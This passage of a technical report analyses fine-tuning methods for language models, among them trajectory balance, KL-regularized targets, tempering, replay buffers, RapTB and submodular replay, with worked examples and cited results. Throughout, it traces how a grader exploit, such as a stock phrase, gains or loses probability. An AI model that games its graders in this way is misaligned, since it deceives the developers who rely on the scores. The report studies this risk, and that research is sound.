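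A tempered likelihood uses no outside score. In a sentence-continuation task, Hu's group used the reward p(Z | X)^(1/T) with a temperature T below 1, so that the model would favor likely continuations. At T = 1 the target is the reference model. Lowering T shifts probability from improbable texts to probable ones. If each of the three strategies were a single text, T = 0.5 would square their probabilities, and the exploit would shrink from 0.1% to about 0.0001%.

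Tempering applies to individual texts, however, and most strategies cover many texts. Suppose the exploit is one stock phrase with probability 0.001, and the ordinary and failing strategies each cover a million equally probable texts. Squaring gives the phrase a weight of 0.000001 and all the ordinary texts together a weight of 0.00000081. The phrase then makes up 55% of the target, even though no grader rewarded it. Hu and colleagues mention a related target that also divides by a power of the text's probability without the prompt, which would reduce the weight of phrases that are common whatever the prompt. Tempering had a less drastic effect in their test with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The sampler's sentences varied more in meaning than those from diverse beam search, a standard search method, even when the search used five times the computation.

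### Leaving out the reference model

In Hu's random-number task, fine-tuning removed a latent bias instead of amplifying one. The model was an instruction-tuned, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. If Hu and colleagues measured its initial divergence of 3.37 in natural logarithms, its answers before fine-tuning were about as varied as an even choice among three or four numbers. They suggest that instruction tuning and the frequency of certain numbers in training text, such as those beginning with 1, may have contributed to the bias.

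After PPO training, most outputs were valid numbers, but the skew from pretraining remained. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the divergence from uniform to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵. The plots use 512,000 numbers per method, and a perfectly uniform sampler would have a divergence of about 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ in a sample of that size by chance alone. If the reported value comes from that sample, GFlowNet fine-tuning left no measurable bias.

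The uniform target could remove the skew because it left out the reference model's probabilities, but leaving them out also removes the protection they give. If the three strategies were single answers and the target were proportional to exp(β r) alone, the exploit would have 99.3% of the target at β = 10. Even at β = 0 it would have a third, because all three answers would be equally likely. The problem is worse in free text, where every meaningless string would count as much as a fluent answer with the same reward. This kind of target is better suited to a task with 101 valid outputs than to writing an essay.

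Papers do not always make clear which target a method uses. Liu and colleagues introduce distribution matching with a target proportional to exp(β r) alone, but their loss contains the reference model, and the end point they derive is the reference probability times exp(β r). At β = 10, the first target gives the exploit a probability of 99%, and the second gives it 14%.

Developers can also keep the reference model and cancel its bias through the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. If β × r equals the logarithm of the desired probability divided by the reference probability, then exp(β r) amplifies each output by exactly the right factor. The paper's example is a simple distribution with two peaks, whose desired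 probabilities are known in advance.

*MaD-RL* instead compares each answer category's desired frequency with its current frequency among the model's samples. One version of its reward divides the desired frequency by the current one and subtracts one. The reward is +1 for a category at half its desired frequency, 0 for one at its desired frequency, and −0.5 for one at twice its desired frequency. The method needs answers that fall into countable categories with known target frequencies, and this version of the reward is undefined for a category the model never produces.

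### Can the target itself be nearly one-peaked?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the target itself puts nearly all its probability on one answer or one kind of answer. Even a perfect optimizer would then lose variety, a loss that researchers usually describe as a failure of training. They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability in it. Their β is the weight on the KL penalty, which is the reciprocal of β in this report, so the values below are converted.

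GX-Chen and colleagues' argument covers two situations. In one, rewards differ and the penalty is weak. If two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 1,000, which the paper describes as a common setting, the better answer is more than 10^43 times as probable in the target. At that β, the exploit in the example would become more probable than the ordinary strategy if its reward were only 0.007 higher.

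In the other situation, correct answers receive equal rewards but have very different reference probabilities. If one correct solution is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also a thousand times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β. More exploration would not correct this imbalance, because it is part of the target.

A small simulation tested the crossover rule with 100 possible outputs and two high-reward peaks, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The reference model favored the lower-reward peak. The rule predicted that the preference would switch at β = 7.6, and in the trained distributions the switch occurred between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

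Some researchers have proposed reversing the direction of the KL penalty to preserve variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the field's focus on the usual direction an oversight and turn to other divergences. GX-Chen's group shows that a reversed penalty leads to a different target, proportional to p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. In the three-strategy example with β = 10, this target gives the exploit 81% instead of 14%. The usual penalty is large when a rare answer becomes common, whereas the reversed penalty is large mainly when common answers become rare, and at this setting the extra reward outweighs it. GX-Chen's group adds that some algorithms, such as GRPO, may have estimated the reversed penalty by accident.

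Their own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It sets a threshold for good answers and uses the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor. It then adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that they all have the same probability as the anchor in the target. On a chat task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one version of MARA scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer instead of 4.0. It did not improve over GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning, and both methods scored below the untrained model on that measure.

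MARA relies on the grader to identify good answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary strategy and the exploit both qualify. If each strategy were a single answer, each would get 50% of the target at any substantial β. This would lower the exploit's share at β = 20 but raise it from 14% to 50% at β = 10.

The objections to GX-Chen's argument differ in strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because the target gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does. That is true, but the probability can be so small that users would almost never see the answer. At β = 20, for example, the failing strategy has a probability of two in ten million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward,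 which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Without a KL penalty, two thirds of the answers would then use the exploit.

A more serious difficulty arises when correct answers earn equal rewards. The target then preserves the reference model's ratios among them, which explains why training doesn't add variety but not why variety disappears. GX-Chen trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the reference model favored. If the reference model had written 1 three times as often as 2, the target would still have contained 25% twos. So either the reference model already favored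 1 extremely strongly, or training reduced variety below the target's level. Any run that collapsed to 2 must have missed its target, because the target also favored 1. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

Dymetman offers an explanation for collapse other than the target itself. A model may be unable to represent the filtered model but find it easy to repeat one passing answer. As β grows, a small gain in the pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each with three possible values. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine sequences. The model generates each token from the previous one alone, so it can't use the first token when generating the last. At β = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 10 it puts 97% on one of them.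 Another model with the same restriction comes almost twice as close to the filtered model, but the training objective doesn't select it.

Dymetman removed the restriction by using a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but training from the reference model at a large β still collapsed, even with exact gradients. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the path of training also affects which answers the model keeps producing.

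## Which samples reach the update

Trajectory balance can't push the model directly toward a strategy until a batch contains an example of it, even if the target assigns that strategy half of all probability. The choice of samples therefore determines which parts of the target the model learns, and how soon.

### The odds of finding a rare strategy

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues drew 64 chains of thought for each question. Suppose a program draws 64 answers per step from the current model and trains for 1,000 steps. If training did not change the probabilities, strategies would appear this often:

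| Strategy's probability | Steps that contain it | Expected appearances in 1,000 steps | Chance of appearing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 6,400 | practically certain |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 64 | practically certain |
| 10^-5 | 0.06% | 0.64 | 47% |
| 10^-9 | 0.000006% | 0.00006 | 0.006% |

Rarity matters much more in sampling than in the target, where it entered only through a logarithm. A strategy that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many draws to find. This keeps both very rare exploits and very rare good strategies out of training.

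Drawing the exploit once makes it more likely to be drawn again. In the three-strategy example, the exploit starts at 0.1% and has a target of 14% at β = 10. If the model has one adjustable number per strategy and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the cat story, a single draw of the exploit raises its probability to about 0.6%. The chance that the next 64 answers include it then rises from 6% to 31%.

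In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how hard the first discovery is. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and used text patterns to label seven behaviors, such as profanity or a Chinese character. They chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behavior, with the behavior's probability ranging from 10^-5 to 10^-1. Each method had to build a sampler that shows the behavior in at least 10% of its responses. They also measured how closely those responses matched the original model's own responses that show the behavior.

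With small budgets, every training method, including GFlowNet fine-tuning, mostly failed to reach 10%. With larger budgets, poor scores usually came from failed runs on the rarest behaviors, where the methods found few examples to learn from. No training method from earlier work was more efficient than a simple baseline that samples from the original model until it has enough examples and then imitates them. At its largest budget, GFlowNet fine-tuning did slightly better than this baseline on one of two measures, but by less than the standard error.

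In these tests, the training signal depended only on whether a response showed the behavior. Hu's likelihood reward also ranks failures, so a middle that nearly fits the ending scores higher than one that doesn't fit at all. Xun and colleagues left out graded signals because somebody has to design them for each behavior. A graded score can guide a model toward a good strategy before its first success. It could also lead the model, through small steps that each score slightly higher, to an exploit it would never have sampled at the start.

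### How unsampled strategies move

A strategy can also become more likely before it has appeared in any batch, because the model uses the same parameters for all its texts. If training makes the model more likely to check its work on easy sums, it may also check more often on hard ones. Exploits can spread in the same way. Hu's experiment on classifying film reviews as objective or subjective gives some indirect evidence. The model labeled 51.7% of reviews correctly before training, and 71.4% of unseen reviews correctly after GFlowNet fine-tuning on ten labeled examples. The updates carried over to new prompts, but the experiment did not test whether a strategy absent from every batch can become more likely.

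The probabilities of unsampled strategies also change simply because all the probabilities must add up to one. In the simplified model at β = 10, drawing the failing strategy once lowers its probability from 9.9% to 1.8%. The update raises the other strategies' numbers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the ordinary strategy rises from 90% to 98% while the exploit falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. A rare strategy can therefore become less likely before the model has ever drawn it, even when its target probability is far above its current one.

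### The current model and a warmer copy

In fresh samples from the current model, a rare exploit and a rare sound strategy are equally likely to appear if they start at the same probability. The probability of whichever scores higher then grows faster. The drawback of sampling this way is that a behavior the model almost stops producing early in training tends to stay rare, because the model rarely samples it again. Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem for their method when the hidden reasoning is complex.

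The easiest remedy is to sample from the same model at a higher temperature. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way to explore, along with entropy regularization, intrinsic motivation, tree search and curriculum learning. Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a strategy begins with a token that has a probability of 0.1%, and a single other token has the remaining 99.9%. At τ = 2, the rare token's probability increases to 3.1%, about 31 times as high.

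Hu's training temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 2, so some samples were less varied than the model's ordinary output. Bartoldson and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to generate text for mathematics and summarization. This lowers the rare token's probability to about 0.005%, so a strategy that starts with it is sampled 19 times less often.

High temperatures also produce nonsense. If the most probable of 50,000 tokens has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, then at τ = 2 the top token's probability falls to 1.3%. Real distributions are less extreme, but errors accumulate over a long answer. If the higher temperature spoils one token in a hundred, a 20-token answer has no spoiled tokens 82% of the time, and a 300-token derivation only 5% of the time. Tempering is therefore better at finding a short exploit, such as a stock phrase that scores well with the grader,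 than a long and careful solution.

### Replay after a single discovery

With a replay buffer, the model does not have to find the same answer again. Hu's buffer is a priority queue ordered by reward. In the film-review task it held 50 chains of thought, and better ones replaced those with the lowest reward as training went on.

Suppose one exploit enters such a buffer with the highest reward, and the program draws 16 answers per step uniformly from the 50 stored ones. The exploit then reaches the update about 320 times in 1,000 steps, even if the model never produces it again. Fresh sampling at the initial probability of 0.001 would give 64 appearances. If the initial probability were 10^-6, fresh sampling would give practically none after the first draw, while replay would still give 320. Replay helps a sound solution to a hard problem in the same way, which is why researchers use such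 buffers. This persistence is inferred from the eviction rule, and Hu and colleagues report no exploit that persisted through replay.

The reward used to order the queue determines whether the exploit stays at the top. A program that ranks answers by the outside score alone puts the exploit first. Hu's reward also includes the text's probability under the reference model. If the exploit is one stock phrase with probability 0.001 and the ordinary strategy is spread over a million equally probable texts, the phrase's reward at β = 10 is about 22, against 0.00013 for each ordinary text, so the phrase stays in the buffer. But if the exploit is also spread over a million texts, each has a reward of 0.00002, and ordinary answers will soon displace them.

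With trajectory balance, replaying an exploit doesn't raise its probability above the target, however often the program draws it from the buffer. Imitating the same buffer would keep making the exploit more likely, even past that target.

Replay can still disturb the path to the target, especially if the program estimates log Z from each group of answers. In the example, the true log Z at β = 10 is 5.05. If replay produces a group that is half exploits and half ordinary answers, the first estimate is 7.5. The ordinary answers then have a residual of +2.5 instead of +0.05, so the program pushes their probability down hard even though it is already close to its target. It stops doing this when the two strategies reach the right ratio.

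### Seeds and demonstrations

A buffer can also start with answers that the developer puts there. For the film reviews, Hu and colleagues filled it with chains of thought that the model itself had written, by means of an inverse prompt that asked for possible reasoning. They then repeated the training without these seeds. The table gives the accuracy on unseen reviews, in percent:

| Labeled reviews for training | With seeds | Without seeds |
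|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 8.9 |
| 20 | 81.1 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 1.7 |
| 50 | 87.7 ± 2.2 | 77.0 ± 5.5 |

With ten labels, the drop is smaller than the spread between runs without seeds, so it could be chance. The drops of 12.4 points with 20 labels and 10.7 points with 50 are less likely to be chance. At test time the model also takes a majority vote over ten chains of thought, and removing this vote as well lowered the score by only another one to three points.

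The seeds came from the model, so the useful chains of thought were already latent. Ordinary sampling rarely found them, even though they were at most five tokens long. A different prompt brought them into the buffer, and training could then amplify them. The same method would bring in exploits if the prompt elicited them, because the buffer sorts samples only by reward.

The seeded training did not always amplify good reasoning. After training on 50 labels, about 52% of the sampled reasons for subjective reviews were "about a movie review" or "about the movie experience". Neither phrase explains why a review is subjective, and the first also made up 7% of the reasons for objective reviews. Both received a high reward because the frozen model assigned them high probability and tended to follow them with the right label. This is weaker than an exploit, since the labels were mostly correct,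 but it is an early sign that the score can favor text that cues the right label without explaining it.

Human demonstrations can introduce a strategy that the model would almost never sample. For the story task, Hu's group seeded the buffer with middles from a dataset of human stories, and seeding mattered even more in their arithmetic task. But trajectory balance raises a demonstrated strategy's probability only up to its value under the target. If a strategy has a probability of 10^-9 under the reference model and earns the same reward as the exploit, its probability under the target at β = 10 is 1.4 × 10^-7. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because it imitates the demonstrations regardless of the target. To make a very rare strategy common, a developer therefore has to either fine-tune on the demonstrations first, so that the new reference model already uses it, or change the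 reward.

Honest demonstrations give the model practice at other behavior but do not remove an exploit. If the training program also draws fresh samples from the model, the exploit is as likely to appear in them as usual. If a demonstration contains an unnoticed shortcut, the model trains on that shortcut without having to find it through sampling.

### Searching on many machines

Bartoldson and colleagues built Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), a system that separates the search for answers from the model updates. Several searcher machines each hold a slightly outdated copy of the model. They generate answers, score them and store them along with the training step at which the copy was last updated. One trainer machine draws from the shared store and updates the model without waiting for new text. Every few steps, the searchers send in their answers and receive the new parameters.

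For each prompt, the trainer draws stored answers from the latest exchange with probability m; these are close to on-policy. Otherwise, it draws from all stored answers based on their reward, either favoring high rewards or sampling evenly across high and low ones. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that using only high-reward answers can cause mode collapse.

The preference for high scores helps an exploit more when the scores are on a larger scale. Suppose one of 20 stored answers to a prompt is an exploit, and each answer's probability of being drawn is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the exploit scores 1 and the rest score 0.5, it makes up 8% of the draws, compared with 5% under uniform sampling. If it leads by 5 points, it makes up 89%. The recent samples counteract this because they reflect what the current model produces.

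To measure the effect of old data, the researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to judge how often its summaries won. The win rate was 0.67 when 40% of prompts used recent answers, 0.82 at 50%, and 0.80 at 60%. The researchers interpreted this as support for mostly on-policy training that tolerates a fair amount of older data. Three values that do not rise steadily are weak evidence for a trend, although the drop at 40% is large. Training was more sensitive on grade-school math problems, where the system worked best when it used recent answers for about 95% of prompts and updated the searchers every two steps.

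Searching with more processors turns up more high-scoring text. The researchers tested this on red-teaming, where a model searches for prompts that make another model respond harmfully, so the goal is to find rare high-scoring text. As they went from 4 to 16 to 64 processors with GPT-2 models, the share of successful prompts rose from 94.5% to 96% to 97.6%, and a measure of variety rose from 0.42 to 0.45 to 0.49. A single processor that searched and trained in turn took 11.9 hours instead of 2.9, but it reached a variety of 0.65 with 96.6% success. A larger search is also more likely to find a flaw in a grader, if the grader has one. TBA's red-teaming store at least discards the oldest answers first, whatever their reward, so an exploit that the model found once and did not repeat eventually leaves training.

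Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, go further and empty the store at every exchange. Their method also minimizes a squared residual, and it still works when the model that writes the answers is more than 400 updates behind the model in training. In their tests it outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and did not lose variety during training. With a pass-or-fail grader, the first update for a problem is zero if every answer in the group fails, so the method needs at least one passing answer.

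Emptying the store keeps exploits from staying in it for long. But Ritter and colleagues also replace the reference model with the latest sampler at each exchange, so an exploit's gains can compound from round to round, as in the method behind the Kimi models.

### Monte Carlo over chains of thought

Some methods rely less on raw samples from the current model. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo with a memory that persists during training and holds one chain of thought for each question. The first chain comes from a separate prompt, which may include the correct answer. Whenever the question comes up again, the current model proposes a new chain, which replaces the stored one only if it ends in the right answer. The update then makes the stored chain more likely, provided that it leads to the right answer. A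 refinement also lowers the probability of wrong proposals, and gives them more weight as the model becomes more accurate.

The rule is a valid Monte Carlo step for the posterior over chains, given the question and the answer. It also keeps training on hard questions that simpler methods tend to drop. Phan and colleagues report better results on grade-school mathematics than fine-tuning on human-written chains of thought. But the average number of visits between successful replacements is one divided by the model's chance of a right answer. If that chance is 10%, the program replaces the chain about every tenth visit, and if it is 0.1%, about every thousandth. Until then, the model may train repeatedly on a chain written with the answer in view. On the hardest questions, this could teach it to justify a known answer more than to find an unknown one. Hu and colleagues expected such methods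 to generalize poorly where good chains are hard to find.

The posterior itself still favors exploits that reach the right answer, because the check covers only the final answer. If the ordinary strategy passes once in a hundred attempts, exploits make up 10% of the accepted chains, as they did with the pass-or-fail grader. Phan's method has no frozen reference model, so this share can grow. If the trained model uses the exploit 10% of the time on new questions, and the ordinary strategy still passes only once in a hundred attempts, exploits make up 92% of the accepted chains for those questions.

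### Steering partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many answers in parallel. At intervals, it gives each partial answer a weight, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. These weights are hard to compute if the grader scores only finished text. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains an additional function, called a twist, to predict from a partial answer how much weight the target gives to its completions. For a target of the form used here, the ideal twist is the average of exp(β r) over the reference model's possible completions. The paper's training method, contrastive twist learning, adjusts the twist by comparing approximate samples from the target with samples from the model.

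Suppose the exploit has a recognizable opening, and a program starts 1,000 answers from the reference model at β = 10. On average, one of them begins with the exploit. The ideal twist is 22,026 after that opening and 148 after an ordinary one, so resampling turns the single exploit into about 141 copies. This matches the exploit's 14% share under the target. The method reaches that share without changing the language model, but cannot lower it. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 answers begins with the exploit, in which case resampling cannot copy it. A sound strategy with a rare opening depends on the same luck, unless the program also uses the twist to choose the next token.

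Learning the twist has a discovery problem too. In the PosteriorBench tests, contrastive twist learning with yes-or-no labels was also less efficient than collecting examples and imitating them.

### Training on the target's own samples

The KL divergence from target to model, often called the forward KL, averages over the target's answers instead of the model's. It becomes very large when the model gives very little probability to answers the target produces often, so minimizing it helps keep the model from losing whole strategies. Following its gradient trains the model to imitate samples from the target. For a pass-or-fail target, one can get these samples by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping those that pass. Xun and colleagues found this baseline hard to beat.

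When passes are too rare for that, the program can draw from the current model and weight each answer by its target probability divided by its current one. An exploit with a current probability of 0.1% and a target of 14% has a weight of 141. Most batches of 64 contain no exploit, and weighting the other answers can't make up for its absence. When one does appear, it outweighs the other 63 answers combined, which have a total weight of about 54.

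*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li et al.) avoids the extreme weights by comparing the target and the model only within a group of sampled answers and replacing the forward KL with a squared error. This makes the updates steadier, but a strategy missing from the group gets no weight.

Unlike trajectory balance, forward-KL training also keeps changing a model that already matches the target. It raises the probability of whichever answers are drawn, and only later draws of other answers cancel the change. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that this sampling noise does not vanish even when the model and target are close. It also finds that when training repeatedly derives a new target from the latest model, the errors can add up until the target loses its variety. A rare good strategy could then be lost by chance alone. If each round used 500 answers, a strategy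 with probability 0.001 would be missing from 61% of the rounds.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences between the two directions of KL divergence, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for more variety. The target is still Dymetman's filtered model, and the choice of divergence affects only how a model with limited capacity or limited training approaches it. If exploits make up a tenth of the reference model's passing answers, they also make up a tenth of the answers from a model that matches the target exactly.

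## Mode collapse in samplers meant to prevent it

The trajectory balance loss is lowest when a model samples from a varied target distribution, but models trained with it can still repeat a handful of answers. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because a computer can list every solution to one of their tasks, which makes it possible to count the correct answers a trained model leaves out.

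### Expressions equal to 24

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to write arithmetic expressions with the value 24, such as 8 × 3 or 5 × 5 − 1. Each expression has three to nine tokens, all digits or operators, and a grammar filter ensures that it is well formed. A correct expression scores 1 and any other scores 0. The researchers report a usual weight of β = 50 on the outside score. At that weight, the target is practically Dymetman's filtered model, which contains only correct expressions, in the reference model's proportions.

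After 5,000 training steps, the researchers drew 6,400 expressions from each model and counted the different correct ones. They compared three losses and four sources of stored samples: a queue that keeps the highest-reward expressions, as in Hu's work; an earlier scheme that also favors high rewards; a new buffer that selects for diversity; and the full list of solutions. The table gives the number of different correct expressions, with the share of correct draws in brackets. RapTB is a modified trajectory balance loss that the researchers propose as a remedy.

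| Source of stored samples | Trajectory balance | RapTB | Subtrajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-ranked queue | 5 (100%) | 247 (99.1%) | 325 (22.9%) |
| Earlier reward-based scheme | 104 (99.9%) | 129 (99.2%) | 292 (31.1%) |
| Diversity-aware buffer | 642 (99.6%) | 1,337 (99.4%) | 331 (6.1%) |
| Full list of solutions | 5,198 (91.9%) | 5,221 (94.5%) | 36 (0.6%) |

With the reward-ranked queue, trajectory balance produced about five different expressions, and nearly all draws were correct. The number of different expressions rose to 642 with the diversity-aware buffer and to 5,198 with the full list. These runs used the same model, loss and scoring rule, so the stored samples account for the difference. The model also had enough capacity for a varied distribution. If all its correct expressions were equally likely, 5,198 different ones among about 5,880 correct draws would imply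 that it could produce roughly 23,000. Training on the full list isn't practical, since anyone who has the list doesn't need the sampler, but it separates finding solutions from learning them.

The loss still had some effect. With the reward-ranked queue, RapTB produced 247 expressions instead of five. Its lead shrank to a factor of two with the diversity-aware buffer and almost disappeared with the full list. Part of its lead probably comes from the samples too, because a model that generates more varied expressions adds more variety to the buffer.

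A reward-ranked queue can make samples less diverse even when its ranking contains no mistakes. All correct expressions earn the same outside score, so ranking them by the full reward orders them by their probability under the reference model. The queue keeps the most probable ones, and replaying them makes the current model more likely to write them again. Drawing about a third of the training samples at a higher temperature, which fell gradually from 1.5 to 1, didn't prevent this.

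### The constant that did not move

Replaying an answer should not push its probability above the target if the learned log Z is roughly correct. Wang and colleagues report a learned value of about 0.06 for the runs with the reward-ranked queue. If the score had a weight of 50 on this task, and the reference model wrote a correct expression once in a thousand attempts, the true log Z would be about 43. A stored expression exactly at its target probability would then have a residual of −43 instead of zero, so each replay would raise its probability further, and training would come close to imitating the buffer.

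The training settings make this explanation plausible. At the reported learning rate of 0.0001, 5,000 optimizer steps can move a parameter by only about 0.5. If log Z used that rate and started near zero, it could not have reached the right value. The error would cancel on average with fresh samples, but these runs relied heavily on replay.

If this is what happened, the collapse onto five expressions came from training with a wrong constant and is weak evidence of how trajectory balance behaves near its minimum. The run with the full list also doesn't show how varied the target is, because that model may have learned to produce its thousands of expressions by near-imitation. The researchers' distance measures don't settle this either, because they compare the model with a uniform distribution over all solutions, while the target gives more probability to solutions that are more likely under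 the reference model.

### Shared openings and short answers

Counting different answers can miss part of a collapse. The expressions 8 × 3, 8 × 3 × 1 and 8 × 3 + 5 − 5 are all different and correct, but they begin with the same three tokens. Wang and colleagues call this pattern prefix collapse, where nearly all the answers share an opening and branch only late. In longer texts it could remove whole strategies, since the first sentence of a solution often commits the model to a method.

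Prefix collapse has been attributed partly to the single residual that trajectory balance computes for a whole answer. A few high-scoring answers dominate the updates, and many of them share an opening. The updates keep reinforcing that opening, while other openings get little training.

This was measured on a second task, in which the model completes a fixed piece of a molecule. It writes up to ten tokens in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as text, and earns a score between 0 and 1 for how much the result resembles known drugs. With trajectory balance and the reward-ranked queue, only 10.5% of the valid molecules reached seven tokens, and 41% of those began with the same seven. With the diversity-aware buffer, 58% reached seven tokens, and only 2% of those shared the most common opening.

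Another failure is length bias, a systematic preference for answers that are too short or too long. With the reward-ranked queue, 60% of the molecules had at most two added tokens, and the median was about two, compared with about seven for the diversity-aware buffer. When the limit rose to 15 tokens, 86% of the valid molecules from trajectory balance with the ranked queue still had five tokens or fewer, and only 1.3% had more than ten.

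Short answers aren't necessarily a mistake. Each added token lowers a text's probability under the reference model, so the target may somewhat favor short molecules. But the runs with the two buffers had the same target, so their median lengths of two and seven tokens can't both match it. The scores suggest that the shorter molecules were further off. The average score was 0.717 with the ranked queue and 0.842 with the diversity-aware buffer. At β = 50, a difference of 0.125 multiplies an answer's weight by about 500, which can offset several improbable tokens. Without a full list of valid molecules, though, nobody can measure the distance to the target directly.

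A trajectory balance run without the reference model in its target did much worse. Only 38% of its molecules were valid, all of the valid ones ran to the ten-token limit, and their variety fell sharply. The reference model's preferences may bias a sampler, but here they also kept its molecules chemically plausible.

### Drift in the probability of stopping

Subtrajectory balance ought to help with shared openings, because it compares many stretches of an answer instead of only the whole. In these experiments, however, it damaged the model's ability to end an answer, a problem Wang and colleagues call termination drift.

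On the expression task with the reward-ranked queue, the average log-probability of stopping where an expression ended was about −80. The model would practically never have stopped there by itself, so it kept writing until it hit the length limit. The loss caused the failure here, not the quality of the stored samples, since only 0.6% of the draws were correct even when those samples came from the full list of solutions.

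Hu and colleagues' version of the loss causes this because every comparison includes two decisions to stop. If the text would score about the same at either stopping point, the scores carry little information about which tokens are good. The model can then reduce the loss by changing its stopping probabilities instead of its token choices. In a ten-token answer, each stopping decision enters ten of the 55 comparisons, so changing one stopping probability can reduce many squared differences at once.

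To test this explanation, the researchers kept only the stretches that start at the beginning of the answer and restored a learned log Z. On the expression task with the reward-ranked queue, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 99.9%, and the typical probability of stopping at the end of an expression rose to about 93%. This supports their view that stretches with arbitrary starting points cause the drift.

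The failure is even clearer in the molecule task, where only 33% of the molecules from the model trained with subtrajectory balance were valid. The model could write valid molecules but often failed to end them before the ten-token limit. Every molecule that ended before the limit was valid, compared with only about 20% of those that reached it.

Larger models had the same problem. The share of valid molecules was 31% with 3 billion parameters, 39% with 8 billion and 80% with 32 billion, while trajectory balance reached at least 99.9% at all three sizes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure is structural and does not depend on the architecture. But the jump at 32 billion parameters suggests that the model still makes a considerable difference. The largest model also came from another family, Qwen3, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

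Termination drift can also distort measures of diversity. When the researchers trained models to write antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids), subtrajectory balance produced chains averaging 49 tokens, compared with 17 for trajectory balance. It also scored 21.4 on a diversity measure that counts the edits needed to turn one chain into another, compared with 7.4 for trajectory balance, but longer chains have more places to differ.

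In a task closer to ordinary writing, the model had to form a sentence from three words, such as "cat", "pet" and "couch". Every sentence from the model trained with subtrajectory balance ran to the 20-token limit. Averaged on a log scale, this model was about two trillion times less likely to stop than the pretrained model. The drift can therefore occur in natural language, but the test covered only ten sets of words, too few to tell how often.

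### What the two remedies repaired

RapTB (rooted absorbed prefix trajectory balance) keeps the ordinary loss on the whole answer and adds a smaller loss on its prefixes. For each prefix, it computes the residual the text would have if it ended there, then subtracts the residual for stopping before the first token, which cancels log Z. Every comparison starts at the beginning of the answer, which avoids the arbitrary starting points that cause termination drift. The added loss also can't change the stopping probabilities directly, because RapTB blocks its gradient through them.

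The "absorbed" part credits the beginning of an answer for what follows it. In 8 × 3 + 5 − 5, the beginning 8 × 3 + 5 equals 29 and would score zero by itself. RapTB replaces this zero with a value based on the best score later in the same answer, so the shared part of a successful answer gets direct feedback. The same rule would credit the opening of an exploit for the exploit's high score.

This credit changes the optimum slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the original loss can't exceed the weight of the additional loss times its value at the exact target. This guarantee is weak with β = 50, because at the exact target a failing beginning of a correct expression misses its new value by about 50. The additional loss has a weight of 0.25, so the bound could be as high as 0.25 × 50², or 625, which would allow a typical residual of 25. RapTB was slightly more accurate than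 ordinary trajectory balance with the full list of solutions, which suggests that the actual distortion is far smaller.

At each update, the diversity-aware buffer, called submodular replay, combines the stored answers with the new batch and keeps a set that scores well on reward, similarity coverage and spread of lengths. Similarity coverage is high if every candidate resembles at least one selected answer, so a near-copy of an answer already in the set adds almost nothing. The length term grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of answers in each length range, so the first answer in a range adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. "Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns. A greedy procedure, which repeatedly takes the answer that adds the most, finds a good set in about ten milliseconds.

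The molecule results separate the two remedies:

| Training | Average score | Token entropy | Structural diversity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, ranked queue | 0.717 | 2.50 | 0.807 | 3.1 |
| RapTB, ranked queue | 0.740 | 2.45 | 0.860 | 6.1 |
| Trajectory balance, submodular replay | 0.842 | 2.78 | 0.889 | 6.6 |
| RapTB, submodular replay | 0.844 | 2.73 | 0.898 | 7.4 |

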